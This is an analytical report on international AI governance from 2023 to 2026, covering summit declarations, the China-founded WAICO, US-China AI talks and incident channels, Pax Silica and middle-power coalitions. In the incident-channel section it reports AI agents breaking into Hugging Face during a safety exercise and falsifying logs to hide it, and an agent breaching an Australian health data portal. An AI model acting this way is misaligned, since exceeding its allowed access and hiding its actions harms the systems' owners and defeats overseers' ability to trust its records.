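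One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, joined 15 other developers in Seoul, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in promising to publish safety frameworks. Each company would define the level of risk it considered intolerable and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The promise was voluntary, but on paper it was stricter for developers than any of the governments' texts, and both American and Chinese companies made it.

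The Paris summit of February 2025 had a wider agenda that included jobs, energy use and the concentration of the AI market. About 60 countries and international bodies, among them China, India and the EU, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. They endorsed priorities such as wider access to AI and safe, trustworthy systems, and supported work on AI's energy use. The United States and Britain refused to sign.

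Their reasons differed. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and he warned other countries against partnerships with authoritarian governments. The British government agreed with much of the statement but thought it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security.

Both countries signed again at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including China, endorsed the summit's declaration. It promotes wider access to AI resources, the use of AI in science, training for workers and the sharing of tools for trustworthy AI. Its initiatives are voluntary, so a government could sign without limiting its own policy choices.

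| Text | Signatories | United States | China | What governments undertook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | To study shared risks and develop national policies |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | To cooperate on safety science through their institutes |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | To work on thresholds for severe risk |
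| Paris statement, 2025 | About 60 | Did not sign | Signed | To pursue wider access, safety and sustainability |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Nearly 90 | Signed | Signed | To support voluntary projects on access, science and trust |

The number of signatories roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi. Over the same period, the summits' subject moved from catastrophic risk to access and economic benefit, on which governments agree more easily. The two texts that both the United States and China signed are among those that require the least of their signatories. Five texts are too few to prove that including both powers makes an agreement less demanding, particularly since the American government changed between Seoul and Paris. A president who opposed global rules would probably have refused a strict text even if China had stayed away.

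### The founding of WAICO

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization on 26 July 2025, during the annual World AI Conference in Shanghai. It invited all "sincere and willing" countries to join the preparatory work, as Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reported, and offered Shanghai as the headquarters. Any interested government, including that of the United States, was therefore invited before the agreement's text was final.

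Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the UN Dialogue opened in Geneva. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The African and Asian founders included South Africa, Algeria, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan.

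Eight more governments signed two weeks later. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By November, China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026). That is about a fifth of the world's states and well below the 66 countries and regions in the Hiroshima Friends Group, though governments can join that group without a treaty.

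Signing a treaty normally shows that a government intends to join it, and the government becomes bound when it later ratifies or accepts the treaty. China was the first to ratify the agreement, by a decision of its legislature on 6 November 2026 (Beijing Daily, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as both the day the agreement takes effect and the date of the Russian government's decree. It may be only the date of the decree, since China had ratified the agreement less than three weeks earlier.

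#### What the agreement provides

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its stated principles are "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits" and a focus on people. Klerk.ru adds that WAICO treats the UN as the central platform for AI governance, so on paper it supplements the UN's work rather than competing with it. China's government is the depositary, so it keeps the original agreement and receives the other members' notices of ratification.

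WAICO's three main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI products work together, and support open-source software and models, according to the RCC's notice *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). The RCC is a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities. Klerk.ru also mentions help with aligning national AI strategies, joint research and teaching, and the use of AI in industry and medicine.

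These functions could bring ordinary practical benefits. Suppose a hospital in Jakarta wants to use a diagnostic model that a Chinese company trained on scans in a different format from the hospital's. The hospital would have to pay someone to write and maintain a converter, and pay again if it changed supplier. A common standard would remove that expense and let the hospital compare several models on the same scans and buy the best.

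The agreement's effect on frontier AI is less clear. Neither summary mentions inspections, limits on computing power or a duty to test models before release. The functions they list would help countries adopt AI, but a developer in Hangzhou would remain about as free as before to train and release a powerful model.

The two summaries also do not specify the organisation's organs, budget or voting rule, though control of it will largely depend on these. Pandaily interpreted the slogan about consultation to mean that all participants would have an equal say. If each member had one vote and decisions required a simple majority, China would have one of 38 votes and could be outvoted. A consensus rule would let any member, including China, block a decision. If votes depended on contributions, China could outvote dozens of poorer members.

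The host would keep its advantages even if every state had an equal vote. An organisation's permanent staff prepare its agenda, write the first drafts of its standards and choose the experts who advise it. If China paid most of the budget and supplied most of the staff in Shanghai, delegates from Togo or Dominica might vote on texts they had little part in writing. A secretariat with staff from many countries and a budget that did not depend on one donor would be better evidence of shared control than the slogan.

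### An open organisation or a second bloc

Chinese officials present WAICO as an answer to exclusion. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports the official view that WAICO puts multilateralism into practice and responds to developing countries' calls to close the digital divide. President Xi Jinping made the same case when he announced its creation in Shanghai. Speaking at the same event, UN Secretary-General Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of China's earlier governance initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He added that a handful of countries or companies could not govern a technology that would shape everyone's future.

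There is good evidence for the need China describes. Delegates in Geneva asked for computing power, data and skills at a meeting that China did not run. Kenya is the only African member of the institutes' network, and the G7 wrote its code of conduct without any developing countries. A government such as Tanzania's or Laos's that wants a formal vote on AI standards has few options, and WAICO at least offers it membership regardless of its political system or allies.

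China has also kept inviting the states that stayed away. It asked the European Commission to join, according to a Brussels report relayed by Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, though the EU had already entered Pax Silica. Before the November summit of APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies, China's ambassador in Washington publicly called on the United States to join. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports his argument that the two powers can compete and cooperate at the same time.

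An invitation is weak evidence of commitment if the host expects a refusal. China would show more commitment to American membership by making concessions for it, such as sharing control of the secretariat or accepting foreign tests of Chinese models. But Washington has not named terms on which it would join, so China's willingness to make such concessions remains untested.

Critics think this openness to every state serves Chinese interests. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) made this case about China's wider AI diplomacy in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, two months before the Shanghai signing. They argue that a country that sets standards can give its companies an edge abroad, and that the spread of cheap open-weight Chinese models already risks entrenching Chinese standards. If other governments also adopt Beijing's approach to regulation, Chinese exporters will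 face lower barriers, while American companies will face extra costs and political dilemmas.

Their concern is partly about content. Chinese rules govern what data a developer may train a model on, what the model may generate, and what reviews it must pass before public release. Wong and Fedasiuk point to a safety benchmark from a Chinese government think tank whose "content safety" category covers politically sensitive topics, including territorial sovereignty and historical issues. If a WAICO member copied such a benchmark into its law, a Chinese developer that had already passed it at home could start selling at once. An American competitor would have to train its model to avoid the same topics or leave the market, and it might face criticism at home either way.

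This is a plausible route to influence, but it depends on which standards WAICO adopts. A common test of "safe" content could include a political position on Taiwan, while a common format for medical scans would not. A developing country's regulator with only a few employees might accept all of the standards because it has no time to write its own. But some WAICO members, including Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, hold competitive elections and have reason to resist a test built around the concerns of the Chinese Communist Party.

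The Business Times' *Waico* argues that WAICO could shape how the world uses AI without formal authority, although many in the West regard its founding as a show. Training courses and free models can spread a way of working long before any treaty requires it. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge that China's engagement may be more performance than substance, but still expect it to earn China diplomatic credit.

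China's invitation also comes with a position on trade. In his opening speech at the Shanghai conference, Xi warned against stretching the idea of national security too far in AI. The United States justifies its chip controls on national security grounds, and The Business Times reads the warning as a rebuke to American policy. A government can join WAICO for the training and still approve of those controls, but Beijing may cite a growing membership as support for its view.

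None of the 29 original signatories or the eight that followed is a G7 or EU country. Several founders, including Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus, are under American sanctions. Their presence makes it politically harder for the United States to join, since a president who did so would have to defend sitting with them in an organisation that China hosts. These countries also belong to the UN, but it was not founded in Shanghai, and the United States has a permanent seat on its Security Council.

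In *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, Yurieva treats WAICO as a rival coalition that China has built around governance, while Pax Silica is built around infrastructure. She also thinks this two-sided picture is too simple, because some countries may join both. Kazakhstan might, since it signed the WAICO agreement in July 2026, weeks after reports that it was about to join Pax Silica. Such a country may want both Chinese training and American investment.

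WAICO is therefore universal under its entry rule. The absence of the United States does not make it a bloc, because Washington chose not to join. Pax Silica, by contrast, selects members for their alignment and excludes China. In practice, though, WAICO is far from universal. China is the only signatory with a large share of frontier AI, so WAICO covers little frontier AI beyond China's.

WAICO could still function as a bloc while remaining open to every state. This would happen if members adopted standards that Western products could not meet, or if China offered cheap computing power only to governments that adopted those standards. It would be less likely if WAICO adopted existing international standards or let members use several sets of standards. In its first months, the organisation has mostly gathered signatures, so it has done little else to judge it by.

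### American objections to global rules

President Donald Trump restated the American position at the APEC leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. He called the technology beneficial but said it has harmful elements that need careful management. He therefore objected to who would manage the danger and how, but did not deny that the danger exists.

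His officials had already given fuller reasons. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI because bureaucracy and central control would hold back the technology's adoption. When the General Assembly voted on the scientific panel, Lauren Lovelace, an American diplomat, called it an overreach of the UN's mandate and warned against ceding authority to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence.

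The economic reason is partly persuasive because global rules would burden some countries more than others. If a treaty required approval before the release of any model trained above a certain amount of computing power, American developers would probably file more applications than anyone else. They would lose sales with each month of delay, while a country with no such developers would lose none. If inspectors could not verify that Chinese developers also complied, American companies might wait for approval while their Chinese competitors released models without it.

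The same rules would also help restrain foreign developers, which the United States cannot do in the same way by itself. Congress can require a test of a model made in California, but it has no power over one made in Hangzhou. By rejecting global rules, the United States keeps its own developers free of them but gives up one way to restrain developers abroad.

The objection about sovereignty applies poorly to the existing bodies. The scientific panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, the Dialogue ends in a summary that nobody signs, and the summit declarations are voluntary. None of them can stop an American company from releasing a model. But Washington can reasonably fear that they might lead to a treaty. The UN's climate panel, set up in 1988, also began by summarising research, and governments drew on its first report when they negotiated the 1992 climate treaty.

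The United States opposes global rules but has still worked with China directly. At Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's account, as relayed by EconoTimes, Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the account describes no specific safety mechanism. A bilateral deal would let the United States bargain with the only other country that has comparable laboratories, without giving other countries a vote.

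Wong and Fedasiuk share the administration's worry about Chinese influence, but unlike the administration, they want the United States to take part in multilateral frameworks and shape them, because other governments will go on writing rules without it. By taking part, the United States could object to a political test while it is still a draft, instead of having to complain later to each country that adopts it. It could do this without joining WAICO by raising its objections in the UN's Dialogue, where it already has a seat and its allies would also be present.

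## Arrangements that fit neither form

Direct talks between the United States and China are neither allied coordination, because they include America's main rival, nor universal coordination, because no other state can join them. Kazakhstan is also hard to place, since it belongs to both the American supply pact and the organisation that China founded. So is the proposal by some policy writers that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil set safety rules without the United States or China.

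### Talks between the United States and China

President Trump and President Xi met three times between May and November 2026, first in Beijing, then in Washington and Shenzhen. In Beijing they agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, 2026). Fudan University (2026) credits that visit with helping to bring AI into the two governments' strategic dialogue. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists were less sure what the newly announced channels would achieve.

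The September visit to Washington led the U.S. and Chinese governments to publish commitments on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. In substance, both commit the countries to exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI and setting up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither quoted passage defines an incident or gives a date for opening the channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, point out that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement and that American officials had announced the channel before the presidents met.

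The two governments' wording differs slightly. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", while China's State Council wrote that they had agreed to establish it, with the next exchange "in November". "Next" implies that officials had already held at least one exchange, but Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* describes the November talks as the first.

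The governments did not agree on a name for the technology either. The American fact sheet claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept writing "AI".

A larger difference was over how much to restrain the technology. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House, Xi spoke of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. The two positions can coexist for now because the September texts do not require any developer to change its practices.

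Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described more ambitious plans in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had earlier suggested that the dialogue could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. These dangers threaten both governments, and discussing them need not reveal how either country builds its best models. A detailed exchange on testing would be harder, since a good test can show a rival what a model can do.

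#### The Shenzhen meeting

The presidents met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called there in general terms for coordination against AI risks, as Global Times (2026) also reported. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two men had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

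Bessent described what Trump and Xi had agreed in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the first, humans should take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". If a ship's defence system had to choose which of twenty incoming drones to shoot first, the first version would require a sailor to take part in that choice, while the second might leave it to the machine. A written agreement would have to specify whether humans must take part in such choices. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

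| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Position by early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Established in September | Agreed in September | Unclear whether officials held the November round |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September | Agreed in September | Still in development in mid-November |
| Exchange of testing practices | Expected, according to Bessent | General call for coordination on safety risks | No known exchange |
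| Humans in military decisions | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent | General call to keep AI under human control | No written text |

EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), published on 12 November, still called the channel "proposed". Neither government appears to have announced since then that the channel has opened. The presidents were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

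Military talks between the two countries are further along. Officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November under an agreement on maritime safety. They reviewed how both sides had followed existing rules for encounters between ships and aircraft, and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A separate group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. But the two militaries had not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, and The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributes the slow progress to differing views within the American administration. The AI channel has no published equivalent of the military talks' written rules or calendar of meetings.

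#### What the incident channel still needs

A government can pass on a warning only if it has received one. Suppose an AI agent built by an American company breaks into a Shanghai hospital's computers during a test. The company has to notice and then tell the US government, which has to judge whether the incident is serious enough to report to China. An official in Beijing then has to receive the message, understand it and contact the hospital in time to help.

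The first step can already fail. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. The second step depends largely on goodwill. No US federal law requires developers to report safety incidents, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an analysis in the Slovenian newspaper Delo. Some states have passed such laws, but federal bills have stalled in Congress. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading American companies signed in September, commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but sets no deadline for telling a regulator.

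China has different gaps. Its government has broad powers over technology companies, but Delo describes an oversight system split among the cyberspace regulator, the industry ministry, the state planning commission and other agencies. Some of these agencies lack technical skills, and many of the best-qualified experts work in private research institutes, which cannot demand a developer's internal logs. A Chinese company might therefore have to tell the government about an incident that no official could properly assess.

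Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need domestic reporting systems, a common threshold for notifying each other, and some technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the threshold to involve serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks and thought anything affecting the command of nuclear weapons should quickly reach both presidents.

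Deliberate attacks will be the hardest to report. A government has no reason to announce an attack by its own agencies, and one that was not involved may still struggle to convince the victim of its innocence. The channel should work better for accidents, because the sender wants the other side to know that nobody intended harm.

### Why two states can matter more than a hundred

Suppose a hundred countries without frontier developers sign a treaty that makes their own companies wait three months for safety tests before releasing a frontier model. The treaty would not delay any frontier models. If only the United States and China signed the same text, nearly every frontier developer would have to wait. When a treaty aims to change how companies build AI, the share of frontier developers it covers therefore matters more than the number of countries that sign it.

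In a bilateral agreement, each government also has to convince only the other. An American official who worries about losing a lead mostly wants to know what developers in Hangzhou and Beijing are doing, and a promise from Norway would not help. Warnings about AI have met suspicion in both countries that they serve the other, and only a commitment that binds both could answer both charges. ChinaTechNews reports that Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as a conspiracy to help China, while Chinese state-backed media dismissed an American executive's warnings as an attempt to help the United States.

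However, high coverage does not produce depth. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the United States and China could agree to. He argued that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept a limit that would lock in their current positions. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home.

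Other states would benefit if these talks prevented a crisis between the two powers, but they would have no say in what the talks cover. Australia has already found that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. A channel between the United States and China would not oblige either country to warn Australia of the next breach. Australia might be warned anyway because of its close ties with the United States, but Togo or Paraguay would have less reason to expect a warning.

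Third states would also have no say over the reporting threshold. American and Chinese officials might agree to report only incidents that threaten a national power grid or cause billions of dollars of damage. If an agent disabled a small country's main bank, the incident could be a national emergency there and still fall below the threshold.

At Shenzhen, the presidents discussed trade and Taiwan as well as AI. Global Times reports that Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Taiwan was not represented at the meeting, despite its importance to chipmaking. There is no evidence that either president traded a concession on AI for one on Taiwan, but other governments would have difficulty finding out if one did.

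China says it wants the UN to have the central role in AI governance, but its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway", according to Yeni Şafak. The two positions are compatible as long as the two governments only exchange views and warnings. If their talks produced limits on AI, China would have to decide whether other governments could negotiate over those limits or only accept them.

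### Membership of both camps

Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, travelled to Washington in June 2026 to join Pax Silica. Three weeks later he was in Shanghai for the ceremony that made his country a founding member of WAICO, according to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn*. By mid-August Kazakhstan was the only country known to have joined both.

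Each membership offers Kazakhstan something different. The country has critical minerals and cheap electricity, and its government has signed a deal worth up to $10 billion to build a "data center valley" involving the American chip company Nvidia. The government also hopes that WAICO will give it a voice in AI standards. Chinese direct investment in the country reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to local officials. Both sums are large for a country of about 21 million people, though they are not comparable, since the first is the maximum for a future project and the second is a single year's investment.

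Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, told The Korea Times that "everyone is hedging." Indonesia has joined WAICO, but Mari Pangestu, vice-chair of its National Economic Council, wants it to be able to belong to both WAICO and Pax Silica and choose the best system. Singapore is already in Pax Silica and has said it is considering WAICO. Saudi Arabia is not a founding member of either group but makes similar choices through its companies. Its AI firm Humain launched a platform built on an open Chinese model in September, and the kingdom has a deal with Nvidia for advanced chips.

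#### The plan to make partners choose

In August 2026 Reuters obtained an undated draft letter from the US State Department that would have ended this freedom (AsiaOne, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, 2026). The draft was addressed to the 35 countries that signed the AI opportunity declaration in June, a wider group than the members of Pax Silica. It warned them that membership of Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The draft did not name China, but an American official told Reuters that it was meant to make clear that countries could not "have it both ways".

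Reuters could not establish when the department would send the letter or whether officials would change it first, and it is still unclear whether any government received it. By October the department had taken a similar position in public, telling The Korea Times that a country could not be a trusted partner in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that advance a competing vision.

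That wording is looser than the draft's. Under the draft, a country might have lost its place in Pax Silica just for signing the WAICO agreement. Under the public version, Kazakhstan could argue that it attends WAICO's meetings and training courses without doing anything substantive. Washington would decide whether to accept that argument, so the vague wording also lets it treat similar countries differently.

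There is no public sign that Washington has expelled Kazakhstan. Kazakhstan did not sign the San Francisco Declaration in November, but neither did most of Pax Silica's 26 signatories, so its absence is weak evidence of expulsion. On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, denied that the administration was forcing countries in the Indo-Pacific to make an "existential choice" between Washington and Beijing. He was speaking about the military balance and did not withdraw the State Department's position on AI.

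A country can belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO without breaking a promise, since Pax Silica is not binding and nothing in WAICO's published functions conflicts with it. Conflict is more likely over particular projects. If a Chinese developer wanted to rent Nvidia chips in a Kazakh data centre, for example, American rules on remote access might forbid the rental even though the Kazakh owner, and perhaps its Chinese investors, wanted it. Kazakhstan would then have to choose, even if no government had formally asked it to.

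China has less reason than the United States to demand exclusivity. Kyle Chan attributes the difference to the United States already having a strong network of allies, while China still has to win partners. China therefore loses little by being open. If most US partners joined WAICO, China would gain influence over them without giving them access to anything it wanted to protect.

#### Brokers between the two powers

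Besides collecting benefits from each power, a country with ties to both might delay its commitments, align with one power only on some matters, or act as an intermediary between competing systems of rules. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) identifies these three strategies in a study of South Korea, Singapore and India. It calls these countries "technological swing states", meaning middle powers with both technical capacity and freedom to manoeuvre.

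The argument for intermediaries is that whoever runs a trusted process for testing AI models gains influence, even without a frontier model. Complete access to a model may still not show why it gives a particular answer, and the United States and China have further reasons to deny each other access. Governments therefore rely more on audits, certificates and records of how a company tested its system. Tran compares this with medicine, where regulators approved drugs through trials and later monitoring without fully understanding how the drugs worked.

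Singapore's AI safety institute, for instance, could test an American and a Chinese model by the same method and report both results. Each government might trust Singapore's findings more than its rival's. But the institute would need access from the developers and permission from both governments, so it could not insist on testing the models they most wanted to hide.

If the United States required Singapore to limit its dealings with Chinese institutions to remain in Pax Silica, Singapore would lose some of the access and trust that make it useful as a broker. Kazakhstan depends less on such access and trust because its influence comes mainly from minerals and electricity.

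### Coalitions without either power

Middle powers are states with considerable economic or diplomatic weight that are still far weaker than the United States or China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none can match American or Chinese AI capabilities alone, but that together they can keep a meaningful choice over the technology. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a Project Syndicate essay in which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that middle powers use their collective weight to promote AI safety. The countries would make access to their combined markets conditional on testing before deployment and on independent audits.

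LaForge and Orr name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU member states as possible participants. They want the middle powers to agree on a safety agenda and clear limits for frontier development in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for greater coordination and an international AI agency.

#### How market access could enforce a test

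The members would first agree on a test and put it into their national laws. A developer that wanted to sell in any of their markets would submit its model to an approved laboratory and let auditors examine its safety procedures. If the model passed, the developer could sell it in every member state. If it failed, no member would allow the sale until the developer had fixed the problem.

The developer would compare the cost of the test with the value of the market. Suppose it makes $10 billion in profit each year from the coalition's members. The test costs $200 million, and a month's delay costs at most $830 million, so the developer would pay about $1 billion to keep $10 billion a year. If a single country that provides $100 million in annual profit demanded the same test, the developer would save money by leaving.

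A larger coalition has more leverage, and its members can share the cost of laboratories. LaForge and Orr also propose joint testing facilities and a common system for monitoring incidents, which would give members some warnings that a US–China channel might not provide.

A country can build the capacity to test frontier AI models without developing them. According to figures Delo cites, American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. Yet Britain's AI Security Institute has a budget of almost $90 million, about six times the $15 million of the main American testing centre. Britain can hire skilled testers, but it still needs developers to give them access to the models.

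#### Whether states without frontier models have leverage

Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment doubt how much influence such states can have. They told The Korea Times that access to advanced AI for countries such as Britain and Germany "depends on the whims of policymakers in Washington and Beijing". If a coalition threatened to close its market, a developer or its government could threaten to withhold the model, which would leave the coalition's hospitals, banks and software companies with weaker systems than their American competitors.

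This threat is credible partly because the supplier may have its own reasons not to sell. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some leading Chinese models. Barring a company from a market is a weak sanction if its government already wants to keep the product in the country.

The coalition would also struggle to hold together. If Japan and the EU kept out an untested model while Brazil admitted it, Brazilian companies could gain an advantage, and companies elsewhere would press their governments to admit it as well. The proposed members have different obligations. India, Japan, South Korea and several European states are in Pax Silica, while Brazil and South Africa helped found WAICO. Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, so Washington could respond to a dispute over AI tests by putting pressure on them in areas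 unrelated to AI.

Businesses within the coalition might not welcome the rules either. Tran cites a 2022 survey in which half of AI startups believed the EU's AI Act would slow innovation in Europe, and 16 per cent were considering stopping AI development or moving abroad. Companies may exaggerate how they will respond to a law before it takes effect, but governments that want investment would still listen to their complaints.

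Middle powers still have leverage despite these weaknesses. American developers want foreign revenue, and they would find it easier to accept a test that adds 10 per cent to the cost of reaching a large market than to lose that market. Some middle powers also control supplies that the United States and China need, such as Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory chips. Using those supplies to enforce safety rules would go well beyond the proposal by LaForge and Orr and would invite retaliation.

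The proposal suits some dangers better than others. It could keep a company from selling an untested medical chatbot in Delhi or Berlin. But unless the rules covered release anywhere in the world, the company could launch the chatbot in California first, and an open-weight model would still reach users in the member states.

A condition on sales also comes too late to prevent accidents inside a laboratory. A test before sale would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. To address these accidents, the coalition would have to make market access depend on how a company trains and tests all its models, including those it never intends to sell. Developers would resist inspections of this work more strongly than tests before sale, and their governments might forbid the inspections.

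## Measuring who coordinates and how deeply

A coalition of middle powers could have more members than the G7 but far less computing power, so comparing the two takes more than one measure. A researcher can check an arrangement's rules to see who may join and its list of signatures to see who has joined. Finding out how much frontier AI the members hold requires estimates of where the world's AI chips are. These measures often give different results for the same body.

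### Scores for fifteen instruments

Guey and colleagues finished the draft of their study in June 2026, a month before governments founded WAICO. Four of the five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the fifth at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. They used public documents to score each of their fifteen cases.

The entry-rule label "values-gated" means that a body requires shared values, and "universal-open" means that statehood is enough to join. The Bletchley and Seoul summits and the BRICS statement on AI are labeled "club", a label that does not appear in the description of the method.

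Breadth is scored from 0 to 1, but no formula is given for the values in between. The EU's AI Act, the African Union's AI strategy and the ASEAN guide all score 0.33, although the African Union has 55 members, the EU 27 and ASEAN 11.

Each case gets a score from 0 to 5 for its formal structure, with one point each for a published charter, permanent staff, a budget, voting rules and a settled list of members. The Bletchley summit scores 2, while the AI Act, which has an enforcement apparatus, scores 5.

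To describe what each body is for, the authors gave its text 0, 0.5 or 1 for the emphasis it places on each of seven families of principles. They then combined five of these into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

For example, a text with full emphasis on sovereignty and development, half on openness, none on rights and half on safety would score 1 + 1 + 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = +2.0. A negative score means that rights and safety dominate. Three terms add to the index and two subtract, so it runs from −2 to +3. A text that stressed all five principles fully would score +1, so a small positive score is weak evidence of a lean towards sovereignty and development.

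The scores for four of the cases are below. Guey and colleagues treat the UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue as one case.

| Case | Entry rule | Breadth | Formal machinery | Orientation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutes' network | Values-gated | 0.25 | 3 | −1.0 |
| Hiroshima Process | Values-gated | 0.30 | 3 | −1.5 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Universal-open | 1.00 | 3 | 0.0 |
| WAICO (as proposed) | Universal-open | 1.00 | 1 | +2.0 |

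The main finding, from plotting breadth against orientation, is that only two of the fifteen cases combine universal openness with a clear lean towards sovereignty and development. They are WAICO and the Global AI Governance Initiative, a declaration China issued in 2023 that scores 1.00 for breadth and +1.5 for orientation. Since a declaration has no staff or members, Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO would be the first standing organisation in that position. They think AI governance is gaining a second centre as a result.

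They also found that entry rules and purposes are correlated. The four values-gated cases score between −1.5 and −1.0 on orientation, and the four universal-open cases score between 0 and +2.0. A separate scale from 0 to 2 measures the emphasis on closing the gap between countries with and without AI. None of the eight Western and like-minded cases scores 2, while six of the other seven do. This somewhat supports China's argument that the Western-led groups have left development largely to others.

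#### How far the scores can be trusted

The finding about WAICO depends on where a "clear lean" begins. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is also universal-open and scores +1.0, half a point below the Chinese initiative. Its placement near the centre is reasonable, since a text that stresses every principle also scores +1. But half a point is the smallest step on any one principle, so a second reader who scored UNESCO's text half a point lower on rights would put it level with the Chinese initiative, and WAICO's position would look less unusual.

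No second reader has checked the scores in this way. Guey and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people may score some cases differently, and they describe a formal test of agreement between coders as a natural next step. They have published their data so that others can run that test.

The link between entry rule and purpose also rests on few cases. Of the four universal-open cases, two come from the Chinese government and two from the UN system. The authors chose cases to represent four blocs, including a Western one and a China-led one, so the selection may explain part of the clustering. An earlier inventory they cite covers more than a hundred bodies.

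The paper considers the objection that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which it left out, might already fill WAICO's place, since the ITU is a UN agency with universal membership and works on the digital divide. It replies that the ITU is a technical agency that does not write general rules for AI, and predicts that the ITU would sit near the centre with the other UN bodies. That is plausible, but the paper does not score the ITU.

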